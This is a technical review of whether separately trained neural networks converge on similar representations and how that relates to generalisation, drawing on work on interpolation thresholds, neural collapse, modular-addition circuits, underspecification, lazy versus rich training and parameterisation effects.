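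What a student learns about a direction depends on how much its training inputs vary along it. If $\lambda$ is that amount (an eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$, where $X$ holds the training inputs), the student learns the teacher's weight in that direction plus a random error of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\lambda$. Two students have the teacher's weights in common but not the errors, so their representations correlate less when the errors are larger. With $\alpha = n/d$ examples per input dimension, the correlation in large networks is

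$$\rho = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}, & \alpha>1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, & \alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, two students with two examples per dimension have a correlation of $5/(5+1) = 0.83$. With 1.2 examples per dimension, the correlation is $5/(5+5) = 0.5$, and it falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the interpolation threshold, a student has just enough freedom to fit its training set exactly. Near this threshold, some values of $\lambda$ are close to zero, so the errors become much larger than what the students have in common.

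With fewer examples than dimensions, a student never sees some directions at all, and its weights there stay close to zero. The additional factor of $\alpha$ in the formula arises because a direction that one student has seen is one the other has also seen only a share $\alpha$ of the time. (The intermediate sum printed in the paper omits this factor, but it appears if the two training sets reveal different random directions.)

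Hussaini Umar and Laio don't plot the correlation itself. They take pairs of inputs that are very close together in one network and measure how predictable the rank of their distance is in the other, which they call the conditional copula entropy. A score of zero means that closeness in one network reveals nothing about distance in the other. In the linear model, the score is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2.$$

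This is about 0.25 for a correlation of 0.83 but only 0.02 for a correlation of 0.5 (calculated here), so moderately similar networks can look almost unrelated on this scale. The proof assumes that the inputs in both training sets vary along the same principal directions, which is only approximately true of separate random samples. Simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units still matched the predictions.

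Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. In student networks with 20 ReLU hidden units, alignment was lowest and test error peaked when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of weights. A higher signal-to-noise ratio increased alignment both above and below this point. But alignment didn't fall to zero, and the error stayed finite.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, pairs of convolutional networks started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of 100 to 25,000 images, with some labels replaced by random ones. Alignment was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. More wrong labels reduced alignment and made the peak in test error more pronounced. Alignment and accuracy therefore mostly rose and fell together in these experiments.

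### Checking the decoupling

Hussaini Umar and Laio base their claim that convergence and generalisation are decoupled on comparisons between signal-to-noise ratios. When examples outnumber dimensions, a stronger signal makes the students more alike but leaves their test error unchanged. When there are very few examples, it makes them more alike and increases their test error.

However, both comparisons use absolute error. Suppose that $\alpha = 2$ and the noise variance is 1. The student's excess error (its test error minus the unavoidable noise) is then 1, whatever the signal variance. If the signal variance is also 1, the student does no better than a model that always answers zero. If the signal variance is 5, the student's excess error is 80% lower than that model's. The correlation between students is 0.5 in the first case and 0.83 in the second.

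This report therefore recalculated the comparison with relative error $e$, the excess error divided by the signal variance. With more examples than dimensions, the paper's formula for test error gives

$$e = \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}\,(\alpha-1)}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

Alignment and relative error determine each other exactly. Any two students with a correlation of 0.5 have a relative error of 1, regardless of how much data they have or how noisy it is.

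The exact relationship breaks down when there are fewer examples than dimensions, where the same calculation gives

$$e = (1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{SNR}\,(1-\alpha)}.$$

With almost no examples, $e$ is close to 1 for every signal-to-noise ratio, because the student answers roughly zero to everything. A stronger signal increases the absolute error there only because the right answers are larger. But equal relative errors no longer imply equal alignment. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, for example (with squared bias and variance also divided by the signal variance):

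| Examples per dimension | Squared bias | Variance | Relative error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Alignment and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, between about 0.68 and 0.77 examples per dimension, more data makes students slightly more alike and slightly less accurate.

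The bias-variance formula explains the difference. With more examples than dimensions, the students' average weights equal the teacher's, so each student's excess error is all variance, which comparing students measures. With fewer examples, the average weights are only $\alpha$ times the teacher's, and comparing students doesn't reveal this bias.

The model also provides little information about hidden layers. In the solution the researchers assume, the hidden layer varies in only one direction, and the output is a multiple of the position along it. Comparing the students' hidden layers is therefore the same as comparing their outputs. Hussaini Umar and Laio also found that, on the same data, a nonlinear network's hidden layer was more informative than a linear network's, in that it predicted distances in the linear network better than the reverse, although the nonlinear network generally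 had higher test error. But the linear network's hidden layer varies in only one direction, while the nonlinear network's can vary in up to 20, so this result probably reflects what each architecture retains rather than a general separation between representation and performance.

### Good predictions without collapse

Networks can also generalise without reaching a canonical form. Hui and colleagues describe a model trained on so much data that it sees each example at most once. It doesn't fit its training set exactly, so its features don't collapse, but it can predict as well as a model that fits exactly. Large language models often train roughly this way.

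Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, prevented collapse by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose, overlapping clusters. The clusters became looser and the angles between class means moved far from the ideal, but accuracy on held-out images stayed the same. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) used a similar technique and found that its own geometric measure of generalisation followed nearly the same course whether or not collapse was suppressed.

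Han and colleagues also tracked collapse in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, where generalisation comes long after memorisation (a delay known as grokking). The features began to cluster while the networks were still memorising. Collapse could therefore have contributed to generalisation, but the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that networks can generalise without it.

They argue that the essential property is flatness, meaning that small changes to the last layer's weights barely change the loss, after an adjustment for the size of the weights. When they penalised flatness during training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on held-out pictures was about 60%, compared with about 78% normally. Guessing would give 10%, so some generalisation seems possible without flatness. Flatness is not sufficient either. Han and colleagues prove that collapse leads to flatness, and Zhu and colleagues found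 collapse in networks trained on random labels, so a network that has only memorised its training data can presumably be flat too. Han and colleagues accept that flatness helps only if the features of the training examples are representative of new data.

These experiments show that generalisation doesn't require one canonical form. They don't show that networks can generalise without resembling one another, because none of the researchers compared separately trained uncollapsed networks. Linear networks provide a clearer case.

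### The same outputs from almost any representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe every way a linear network with one hidden layer can fit its training data as well as possible. The hidden layer has to preserve the input directions that matter for the task, but it can also include almost anything from the other directions in which the training inputs vary, as long as the output weights cancel it.

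Suppose the inputs are two independent numbers $u$ and $v$ with variance 1, and the task is to output $u$. One network has the hidden activations $(u, 0)$ and outputs the first unit. Another has $(u+10v,\, v)$ and subtracts ten times the second unit from the first. Both give the right answer for every input, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.01 (calculated here).

To show how freely hidden representations can vary, Braun and colleagues took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose new weights that arranged its hidden representations of the items in the outline of an elephant. The network's answers didn't change, although the distances between these representations were no longer related to the hierarchy.

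They then asked which additional requirements would remove this freedom:

| Requirement | Effect on the hidden representation |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible error on a second, unseen data set | Still largely free |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | Still largely free |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |

Error on new data and the effect of noise in the inputs depend only on the function that the network computes, so neither constrains the representation. The effect of noise in the weights also depends on the representation, because an error in an output weight matters more if the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight matters more if the output weights are large. Braun and colleagues show that the expected damage is smallest when the hidden activations and the output weights are jointly as small as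 possible, and only representations determined by the task achieve this. In the example, equally small random errors in every weight would do about a hundred times as much damage to the second network as to the first (calculated here).

These results suggest a reason for networks to converge that is unrelated to generalisation. If training favours weights that tolerate small errors, separate networks will develop similar representations, much as they do because of gradient noise in the perfect Platonic theorem. But a trained network's weights normally stay fixed, so this tolerance doesn't affect its test error.

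Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in the representations of nonlinear networks. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training pictures together resembled an image of two elephants, without changing any of its answers on the training set. In a separate test, they rescaled or duplicated hidden units, or added useless ones, in ways that preserve the network's outputs exactly. Test error stayed the same, but it generally rose faster than in the original networks when they added noise to the weights.

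The best objection is that Braun and colleagues show only that solutions with elephants in their hidden layers exist, not that training finds them. They point out that gradient descent may well lead to the solutions determined by the task. If so, trained networks may both generalise and converge in practice. But convergence would still not be the reason they generalise, because one could scramble their hidden layers without changing any prediction.

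### Clocks and pizzas

Ordinary training can also lead to different solutions that work equally well. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had learned to add numbers modulo 113 by placing them on circles and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023) found that networks can use the circles differently.

Adding 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock face, which works modulo 12, shows the difference (this report's own example). Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The "clock" method adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°.

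The pizza method fails on a single circle when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers go round at different speeds, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found that a network's architecture influenced which method it learned. Transformers with ordinary attention, which weights inputs differently from case to case, tended to learn the clock method, while those with constant attention used the pizza method. Some networks used both methods side by side.

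Even networks with the same architecture can learn modular addition using different frequencies, meaning the number of times the numbers wrap around each circle in the representation. The choice of frequencies often depends on the random seed. With a prime modulus such as 113, the patterns for different frequencies are uncorrelated. Two networks that shared no frequencies and used no other features could therefore both get every new sum right, even though their representations of the individual numbers would have a linear CKA of exactly 0 (calculated here for idealised circles).

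*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are different algorithms. It argues that all such networks, both transformers and simpler ones, use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for instance, any number from 0 to 11 can be identified by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. A prime modulus has no such divisors, but each circle can still narrow the answer down to roughly suitable candidates, and a few circles together leave only one. According to the paper, the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

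If they are right, networks for modular addition converge on an abstract procedure but not on particular activations. This is a stronger claim than that they all add correctly, since a table of sums would do that too. Defenders of the Platonic view could then reply that the similarity scores compare the wrong things. But this reply makes convergence harder to test. Researchers identified the shared procedure by reverse-engineering networks for a task with known mathematics, and there is not yet a comparable way to decide whether two image classifiers share an abstract procedure.

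### One picture, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) study a more visible difference. Their networks take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so each network draws a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used SGD to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

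The outputs were nearly identical, but the hidden layers looked very different. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, individual units corresponded to recognisable parts and symmetries, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the SGD network, pieces of the skull were scattered over many units, and changing a weight usually just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled.

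This example shows how little can be inferred about a network's representations from its outputs, but it isn't quite a case of generalisation without convergence, because the SGD networks learned from the pixels of the finished picture and there is no new data on which to measure test error. The researchers suspect that fractured representations make large models worse at generalising, at creative tasks and at learning new things, but their experiments don't establish this. The comparison also doesn't show how much two SGD networks with different seeds would differ, because the breeders favoured pictures that led to interesting new ones over many generations, whereas SGD optimised only for a match with the final image.

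### Runs that differ on unfamiliar data

Training runs with the same accuracy on ordinary test data can behave very differently on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed.

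On ordinary test sentences, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to expose a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the two sentences contain the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The shortcut works well on the training data, so training did little to make the runs behave alike where the shortcut fails.

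D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging and other applications, and named it underspecification. Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for signs of it in the weights of text classifiers. They gradually blended the weights of one network into those of another and measured the loss along the way. The networks fell into clusters, and the loss stayed low when both networks came from the same cluster but rose when they didn't. On sentences designed to expose shortcuts, networks in one cluster behaved as though word order didn't matter, and those in another relied on simple rules of syntax. The runs had settled on a small number of strategies that ordinary test data barely distinguished.

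Runs don't always diverge this much. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty pretraining runs of small language models, ten seeds for each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. But the team mostly used standard tests, and McCoy's runs had looked consistent on those too.

Comparing representations instead of answers has the same problem, because similarity also depends on the test data. Kapoor and colleagues found this with altered pictures. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows how it can happen even when two systems work in completely different ways. In one system, the similarity of two items depends on the distance between them. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If two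 groups of items are far apart and lie in different directions, both systems separate them, and the two systems' tables of similarities correlate strongly. If the groups lie in the same direction but at different distances from the origin, only the first system separates them.

In an example from Dujmović and colleagues, the same systems appear to match on birds and bicycles but not on dogs and aeroplanes. High similarity on familiar data may therefore mean only that two features coincide there, such as distance and direction in this example, or shared words and shared meaning in the sentences that McCoy and colleagues used. Networks that rely on different features will then agree until they are tested on data in which those features don't coincide.

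## How parameterisation decides what training converges to

When several features fit the training data equally well, the data can't determine which of them a network will rely on. That depends partly on the parameterisation, which is the way the network's adjustable numbers specify a function. Two parameterisations can express the same set of functions, yet training may reach one function in every run with the first and a different function in every run with the second. Agreement between runs could then reflect the choice of parameterisation and have little to do with the structure of the data.

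### How the outputs move

Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights $\theta$ according to $d\theta/dt = -\nabla_\theta L$. Let $f$ be the list of the network's outputs on all the inputs we care about, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta L = J^{\top}\nabla_f L$. The outputs move at the rate $J\,d\theta/dt$, and therefore

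$$\frac{df}{dt} = -JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_f L.$$

The last factor is the direction in which the loss would rise fastest if we could change each output freely, and it is the same for every parameterisation. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$, called the tangent kernel, has a row and a column for each input. An entry is large when the outputs for its two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so that a step that corrects one output also changes the other.

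This matters for generalisation because the training loss does not include the network's outputs on new inputs. Training changes those outputs only through the entries of $JJ^{\top}$ that connect the new inputs to the training inputs.

If the weights are a function of other parameters, $\theta = g(\varphi)$, with derivative $G = \partial\theta/\partial\varphi$, then the outputs' derivative with respect to $\varphi$ is $JG$ and the kernel becomes $JGG^{\top}J^{\top}$. Rotating the weights leaves the kernel unchanged, but most other reparameterisations change it. For example, writing a single weight as $\theta = c\varphi$ multiplies that weight's contribution to the kernel by $c^2$, which has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by $c^2$.

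Natural gradient descent removes this dependence in the limit of small steps. It first chooses a measure of how different two functions are, such as their average squared difference over all inputs. Let $F$ be the matrix that gives this difference for small changes in the weights. The method then follows $d\theta/dt = -F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$. In terms of $\varphi$, the matrix becomes $G^{\top}FG$ and the gradient becomes $G^{\top}\nabla_\theta L$, so if $G$ is invertible,

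$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = G\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -G\,(G^{\top}FG)^{-1}G^{\top}\nabla_\theta L = -F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L.$$

The factors of $G$ cancel, so the network passes through the same functions whether we adjust $\theta$ or $\varphi$. With finite steps the cancellation is only approximate, because a straight step in $\varphi$ is usually a curved path in $\theta$.

### Two weights and one equation

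The smallest interesting case has two weights and one training example. The model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the example has the input $(1, 2)$ and the label 2. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$ fit it perfectly. (The figures for this model are calculated here.)

Suppose first that gradient flow adjusts $w_1$ and $w_2$ directly, starting from zero. The gradient always points along $(1, 2)$, so the weights move along that line and converge to $(0.4, 0.8)$, where the equation holds.

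*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that writes each weight as $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. Every real number is a difference of two squares, so the model can express the same functions as before. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ both start at a value $\alpha$, each $w_i$ again starts at zero. But each $w_i$ now moves $4(u_i^2+v_i^2)$ times as fast as it would if we adjusted it directly, so a weight speeds up as it grows. The second weight has the larger gradient, so it grows faster at first, and this growth speeds it up further.

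Solving the equations of motion gives $w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh\tau$ and $w_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh 2\tau$, where $\tau$ rises from zero until the model fits the example. The result depends on the starting value:

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

Training from a large start gives nearly the same answer as training the weights directly, while training from a very small start gives an answer close to $(0, 1)$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for any number of weights, training from a large start converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data, and training from a vanishingly small start converges to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The sum of absolute values is 1 for $(0, 1)$ and 1.2 for $(0.4, 0.8)$. Minimising this sum tends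 to set many weights to zero.

Which solution generalises better depends on the true weights. If new inputs have two independent features with variance 1, the expected squared errors are as follows:

| True weights | Direct weights, $(0.4, 0.8)$ | Squared weights with a tiny start, $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 .2 | 0 |
| $(0.4, 0.8)$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 3.2 | 5 |

All three rows fit the training example. The last row shows that a preference for zeros can fail even when one of the true weights is zero, because the training example made the wrong weight grow.

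Each method reaches the same function every time, so any two runs within a column converge completely, although the error ranges from 0 to 5 across the table.

Natural gradient would reach the same solution with both parameterisations, but that solution would depend on how we measure differences between functions, so it gives no reason to prefer either row. If we measure them on inputs like those above, natural gradient reaches $(0.4, 0.8)$ with direct or squared weights. (The squared weights are redundant, so $F$ has no inverse and we have to use its pseudo-inverse.) If the second feature had four times the variance of the first in those inputs, it would reach $(1, 0.5)$.

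### When the preference pays off

With more weights, the difference in test error can be very large. Woodworth and colleagues consider a problem with $d$ input features, of which only $r$ affect the label. When its weights start very small, the squared model needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to generalise well. When they start large, it fits the training set just as well but needs on the order of $d$ examples to generalise. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, that is about 90 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

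They also study matrix completion, in which a learner sees some entries of a table, such as people's film ratings, and has to fill in the rest. The model represents the table as a product of two matrices. Training from small enough initial values favours low-rank tables, and in their experiments it recovered a true table of low rank. Training from large initial values favours the table with the smallest sum of squares, which has a zero in every entry the learner hasn't seen. Runs with large initial values would therefore agree on all the missing entries without having learned anything about them.

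Training starts slowly from tiny weights because the gradient there is almost zero. In the squared model, the starting weights may have to be exponentially small for the preference for zeros to take full effect. In analogous models with three or more layers, moderately small weights are enough, which Woodworth and colleagues suggest may explain some of the benefit of depth. They also experimented with deep nonlinear networks and concluded that standard starting weights put those networks between the two extremes.

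### Lazy and rich training

The two extremes are called lazy and rich training. In lazy training the weights and hidden representations barely move, so $JJ^{\top}$ stays almost constant and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In rich training the representations change substantially, and the kernel changes with them. If the squared model's weights start at 10, they change by about 0.2% before the model fits the example. If they start at 0.01, one of them grows about a hundredfold.

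A lazy network can still learn, because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a layer sums the contributions of $n$ hidden units and multiplies the total by $1/\sqrt n$. If every output weight moves by $1/\sqrt n$ in the right direction, the output changes by about $n \times 1/\sqrt n \times 1/\sqrt n = 1$. With 10,000 units, each weight has to move by only 0.01. If the multiplier is $1/n$, each weight has to move by about 1 to produce the same change, and the features have to change too.

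Simon and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment first reported by Chizat and colleagues in 2019. A network with 200 hidden units is trained to imitate a teacher network with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the 200 units grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three. With a multiplier 300 times as large, they hardly move, but the loss still falls. Changing the multiplier can therefore determine whether the same architecture learns its teacher's features or keeps its random ones.

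Rich training can also erase differences between starting weights. Suppose that, in the two-weight example, $u_1$ and $v_1$ start at twice the value of $u_2$ and $v_2$. From a large start, the model now reaches $(1, 0.5)$ instead of $(0.4, 0.8)$, but from a vanishingly small start it still approaches $(0, 1)$. Both results follow from Woodworth and colleagues' general theorem. In this model, rich runs therefore converge on the same solution even when different starting weights would lead lazy runs to different ones. Rich runs also generalise better than lazy ones if the true weights are sparse, but converging on $(0, 1)$ makes the predictions worse if the true weights are $(0.4, 0.8)$.

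This forgetting has limits. In a network where each weight is a product $u_iv_i$ across two layers, the balance between the layers matters as well as the overall scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) describes the imbalance by a number $s$ between −1 and 1, with zero for balanced layers, and shows that the starting scale acts as if it were multiplied by

$$\frac{1+s^2}{1-s^2}.$$

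At $s = 0.9$ this factor is about 9.5, so a fairly small but unbalanced initialisation can behave like a large one. In the paper's simulations, where the true weights are sparse, balanced initialisations gave the lowest test error.

The type of loss also matters. The two-weight example uses squared error, so training stops when it reaches the minimum. A classifier trained on the usual losses can always reduce its loss further by becoming more confident. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), the diagonal networks it studies reach the rich solution from any starting scale if training continues indefinitely. The starting scale then determines how long this takes, and two classifiers with perfect training accuracy may be at different stages of the same process.

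Lazy training is also relevant in practice. Simon and colleagues note recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy. However, they regard the lazy theory as a poor guide to ordinary training because it overestimates how much data networks need.

### Agreement before any training

Very wide networks can have similar representations before they have learned anything. Take a hidden layer of $n$ units with random incoming weights $w_i$ and the activation function $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$. The average product of its activations for two inputs is

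$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x').$$

This is an average over independent random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider. That value depends on the two inputs, the activation function and the distribution of the weights, but not on the random seed. Simon and colleagues cite this as an explanation of convergence in networks with random features. The same reasoning applies to the tangent kernel.

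For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the limit is $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16. A layer of 100 units typically differs from this limit by 0.05, and a layer of 10,000 units by 0.005 (calculated here). As the width grows, the table of inner products converges to the same values for every seed, so the linear CKA between any two such layers approaches 1, even though none of these networks can classify anything.

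Now suppose we train only the output weights, using true labels for one pair of networks and random labels for another. All four networks have practically the same hidden representation throughout training, but only the first pair can generalise. The labels determine what the output weights learn, within the limits set by the representation.

The shuffled baselines described earlier wouldn't remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling one network's inputs breaks their correspondence with the other's, so two untrained networks would still score far above the baseline. To test fairly whether training makes networks of the same architecture converge, researchers also have to compare them with untrained copies. Kapoor and colleagues did this and traced much of the similarity in deeper layers to training.

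### Choosing what a wide network converges to

Researchers who want to study infinitely wide networks have to decide how the starting weights, multipliers and learning rates should change with width. The maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for doing so that keeps training rich. Simon and colleagues give an account of the analysis by Yang and Hu (2021), which writes each of these quantities as a constant times a power of the width, for example

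$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot n^{c}$$

for the learning rate, and asks which exponents give sensible training as $n$ grows. Some choices make the network's activations explode, and others stop it from learning. All the remaining choices lead to one of two kinds of limit. In one the features are frozen, as in lazy training, and in the other they evolve. μP belongs to the second kind.

Both sets of rules can describe the same functions at any finite width. As width grows, however, networks converge to a limit in which the hidden layers learn under one set of rules but not under the other. In both cases, wider networks should be more similar to one another.

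μP became popular for a practical reason. When researchers trained transformers of different widths on a collection of Wikipedia text, the best learning rate under the standard rules fell as the networks got wider. Under μP it stayed nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model cheaply and use the same settings for a large one. The theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why this works at the widths people use. Simon and colleagues point to studies from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle down quickly as it gets wider and largely determine the best settings.

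*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* tested how closely real networks approach such a limit by comparing networks of different widths, trained in the rich regime on a stream of fresh data. Early in training, wide networks had identical loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, this agreement lasted throughout training at realistic widths. The networks' internal representations and responses to large learning rates were also consistent across widths.

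On harder tasks, such as ImageNet and language modelling, the networks became less alike as training went on. The paper traces this to random variation from the starting weights and to what it calls the bias of narrower width. The random variation is inversely proportional to the width, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. Averaging does not remove the bias, since an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Narrow networks would therefore still share this error even if they all agreed.

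Depth requires a similar choice. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total. To keep that total from growing indefinitely as layers are added, one can multiply each layer's contribution by $1/\text{depth}$ or by $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

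Many theorists also share what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones and usually perform worse because of the approximation. If this is right, it offers another explanation for the correlation between similarity and accuracy. Larger networks would be more alike because they are closer to the same limit, and more accurate because that limit performs well. Neither would cause the other. Morcos and colleagues' strong correlation between similarity and accuracy, which they obtained by varying width, is what this account predicts. (This is an inference made here, and Simon and colleagues stress that no one has yet made the hypothesis precise.)

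### The noise term depends on the parameterisation too

In the perfect Platonic theorem, among weights that compute the same function, noisy steps favour those with a small expected squared gradient, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$. This quantity depends on the parameterisation. If $\theta = g(\varphi)$ and $G$ is the Jacobian of $g$, the gradient with respect to $\varphi$ is $G^{\top}\nabla_\theta\ell$, which generally has a different length from $\nabla_\theta\ell$.

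A network with two independent modes shows the consequences (this is this report's own calculation). Each input $x_j$ has its own hidden unit, with activation $a_jx_j$, and its own output, $b_ja_jx_j$. The inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as does the noise in each label, and the best function has $b_ja_j = 4$ for both modes. At any such solution, the expected squared gradient is

$$4\,(a_1^2 + b_1^2 + a_2^2 + b_2^2).$$

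It is smallest when $a_j = b_j = 2$, so the hidden layer has $a = (2, 2)$.

Now write the first incoming weight as $a_1 = 4v_1$ and train $v_1$ instead. The derivative with respect to $v_1$ is four times the derivative with respect to $a_1$, so the expected squared gradient becomes

$$4\,(a_1^2 + 16b_1^2 + a_2^2 + b_2^2).$$

With $b_1a_1 = 4$, this is smallest at $a_1 = 4$ and $b_1 = 1$, while the second mode is unchanged. The hidden layer now has $a = (4, 2)$. The network computes the same function and has the same test error, but the linear CKA between the two hidden layers is

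$$\frac{(2\cdot4)^2 + (2\cdot2)^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{16^2+4^2}} \approx 0.86.$$

Runs that share a parameterisation would agree perfectly with each other, but agreement between the two groups is imperfect even though they have the same data, best function and kind of noise.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ziyin and Chuang put fixed matrices only at the two ends of the network. The calculation gives the same CKA for full weight matrices if the fixed factor of 4 sits between the two trained layers. A factor applied equally to the whole layer would only rescale its representation, which CKA ignores. Uneven factors change the geometry, as would uneven learning rates. The theorem's universality therefore covers networks whose trained weights all follow the same update rule.

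Ziyin and Chuang also point out that the order of two limits matters. If we let the learning rate go to zero and then train forever, we get gradient flow. If we train forever at each learning rate and then make the rate smaller, the noise has time to move the weights to the canonical solution. They suggest that this may be a fundamental problem for theories of lazy and rich training that let the learning rate go to zero first. How closely a real run resembles either case depends on its length and its learning rate.

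### Optimisers

Even with the same parameterisation and start, different optimisers can reach different functions. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Without the running averages, this makes every weight move at the same speed. In the two-weight example, both direct weights would then grow equally from zero and stop at $(2/3, 2/3)$ (calculated here), whereas gradient flow stops at $(0.4, 0.8)$.

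Some changes to an optimiser hardly matter. Simon and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for SGD: doubling both the learning rate and the batch size and taking half as many steps usually leaves the training path nearly unchanged. But their review also cites studies, several from 2025, in which optimiser settings had lasting effects on how well a network generalised and how far it could be compressed.

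Cohen and colleagues (2025), whose work Simon and colleagues summarise, offer part of an explanation. When each step uses the whole training set, large learning rates make the weights oscillate in directions where the loss curves sharply. On average, the weights then follow gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature. This description closely matches the paths that realistic networks take under several optimisers, whose settings determine the form and strength of the penalty. Curvature depends on the parameterisation for the same reason that the length of the gradient does.

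Simon and colleagues regard the penalty on the gradient's length as an additional and apparently weaker effect. If they are right, this penalty, which produces perfect agreement in the Platonic theorem, may not be the main force in practice. The curvature description so far mainly covers training without random batches, and they list the effect of curvature on the finished network as an open problem.

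These results are indirect evidence about representations. A different path through weight space will generally end with different hidden layers, but compressibility and test error don't measure how much the layers differ. Earlier work by Morcos and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They found that networks clustered by learning rate, even though many of them had similar test accuracy.

### Does everything come down to the parameter-function map?

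The view of deep learning as a search for short programs comes with an argument that whatever makes neural networks special must lie in the parameter-function map. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which combines this map with a measure of how far the resulting function is from the training labels. For squared error, that measure is convex, and it is the same for a neural network as for a polynomial, which usually learns far less well.

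A convex loss decreases all the way along a straight line from the current function to the best one. A network could follow that line if its weights let its outputs change freely, but in practice it can only follow paths allowed by the map from weights to functions. If that map connects simple functions to more complex ones by fairly direct paths, gradient descent can build up a solution gradually without searching through every possible program. This last step of the argument is speculative, since no one has defined the relevant notion of a direct path for programs.

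The gradient flow equation supports much of this. In it, only the starting point and $J$, the derivative of the parameter-function map, differ between architectures. The volume argument depends on the same map, because reparameterising the weights changes how much volume each function takes up.

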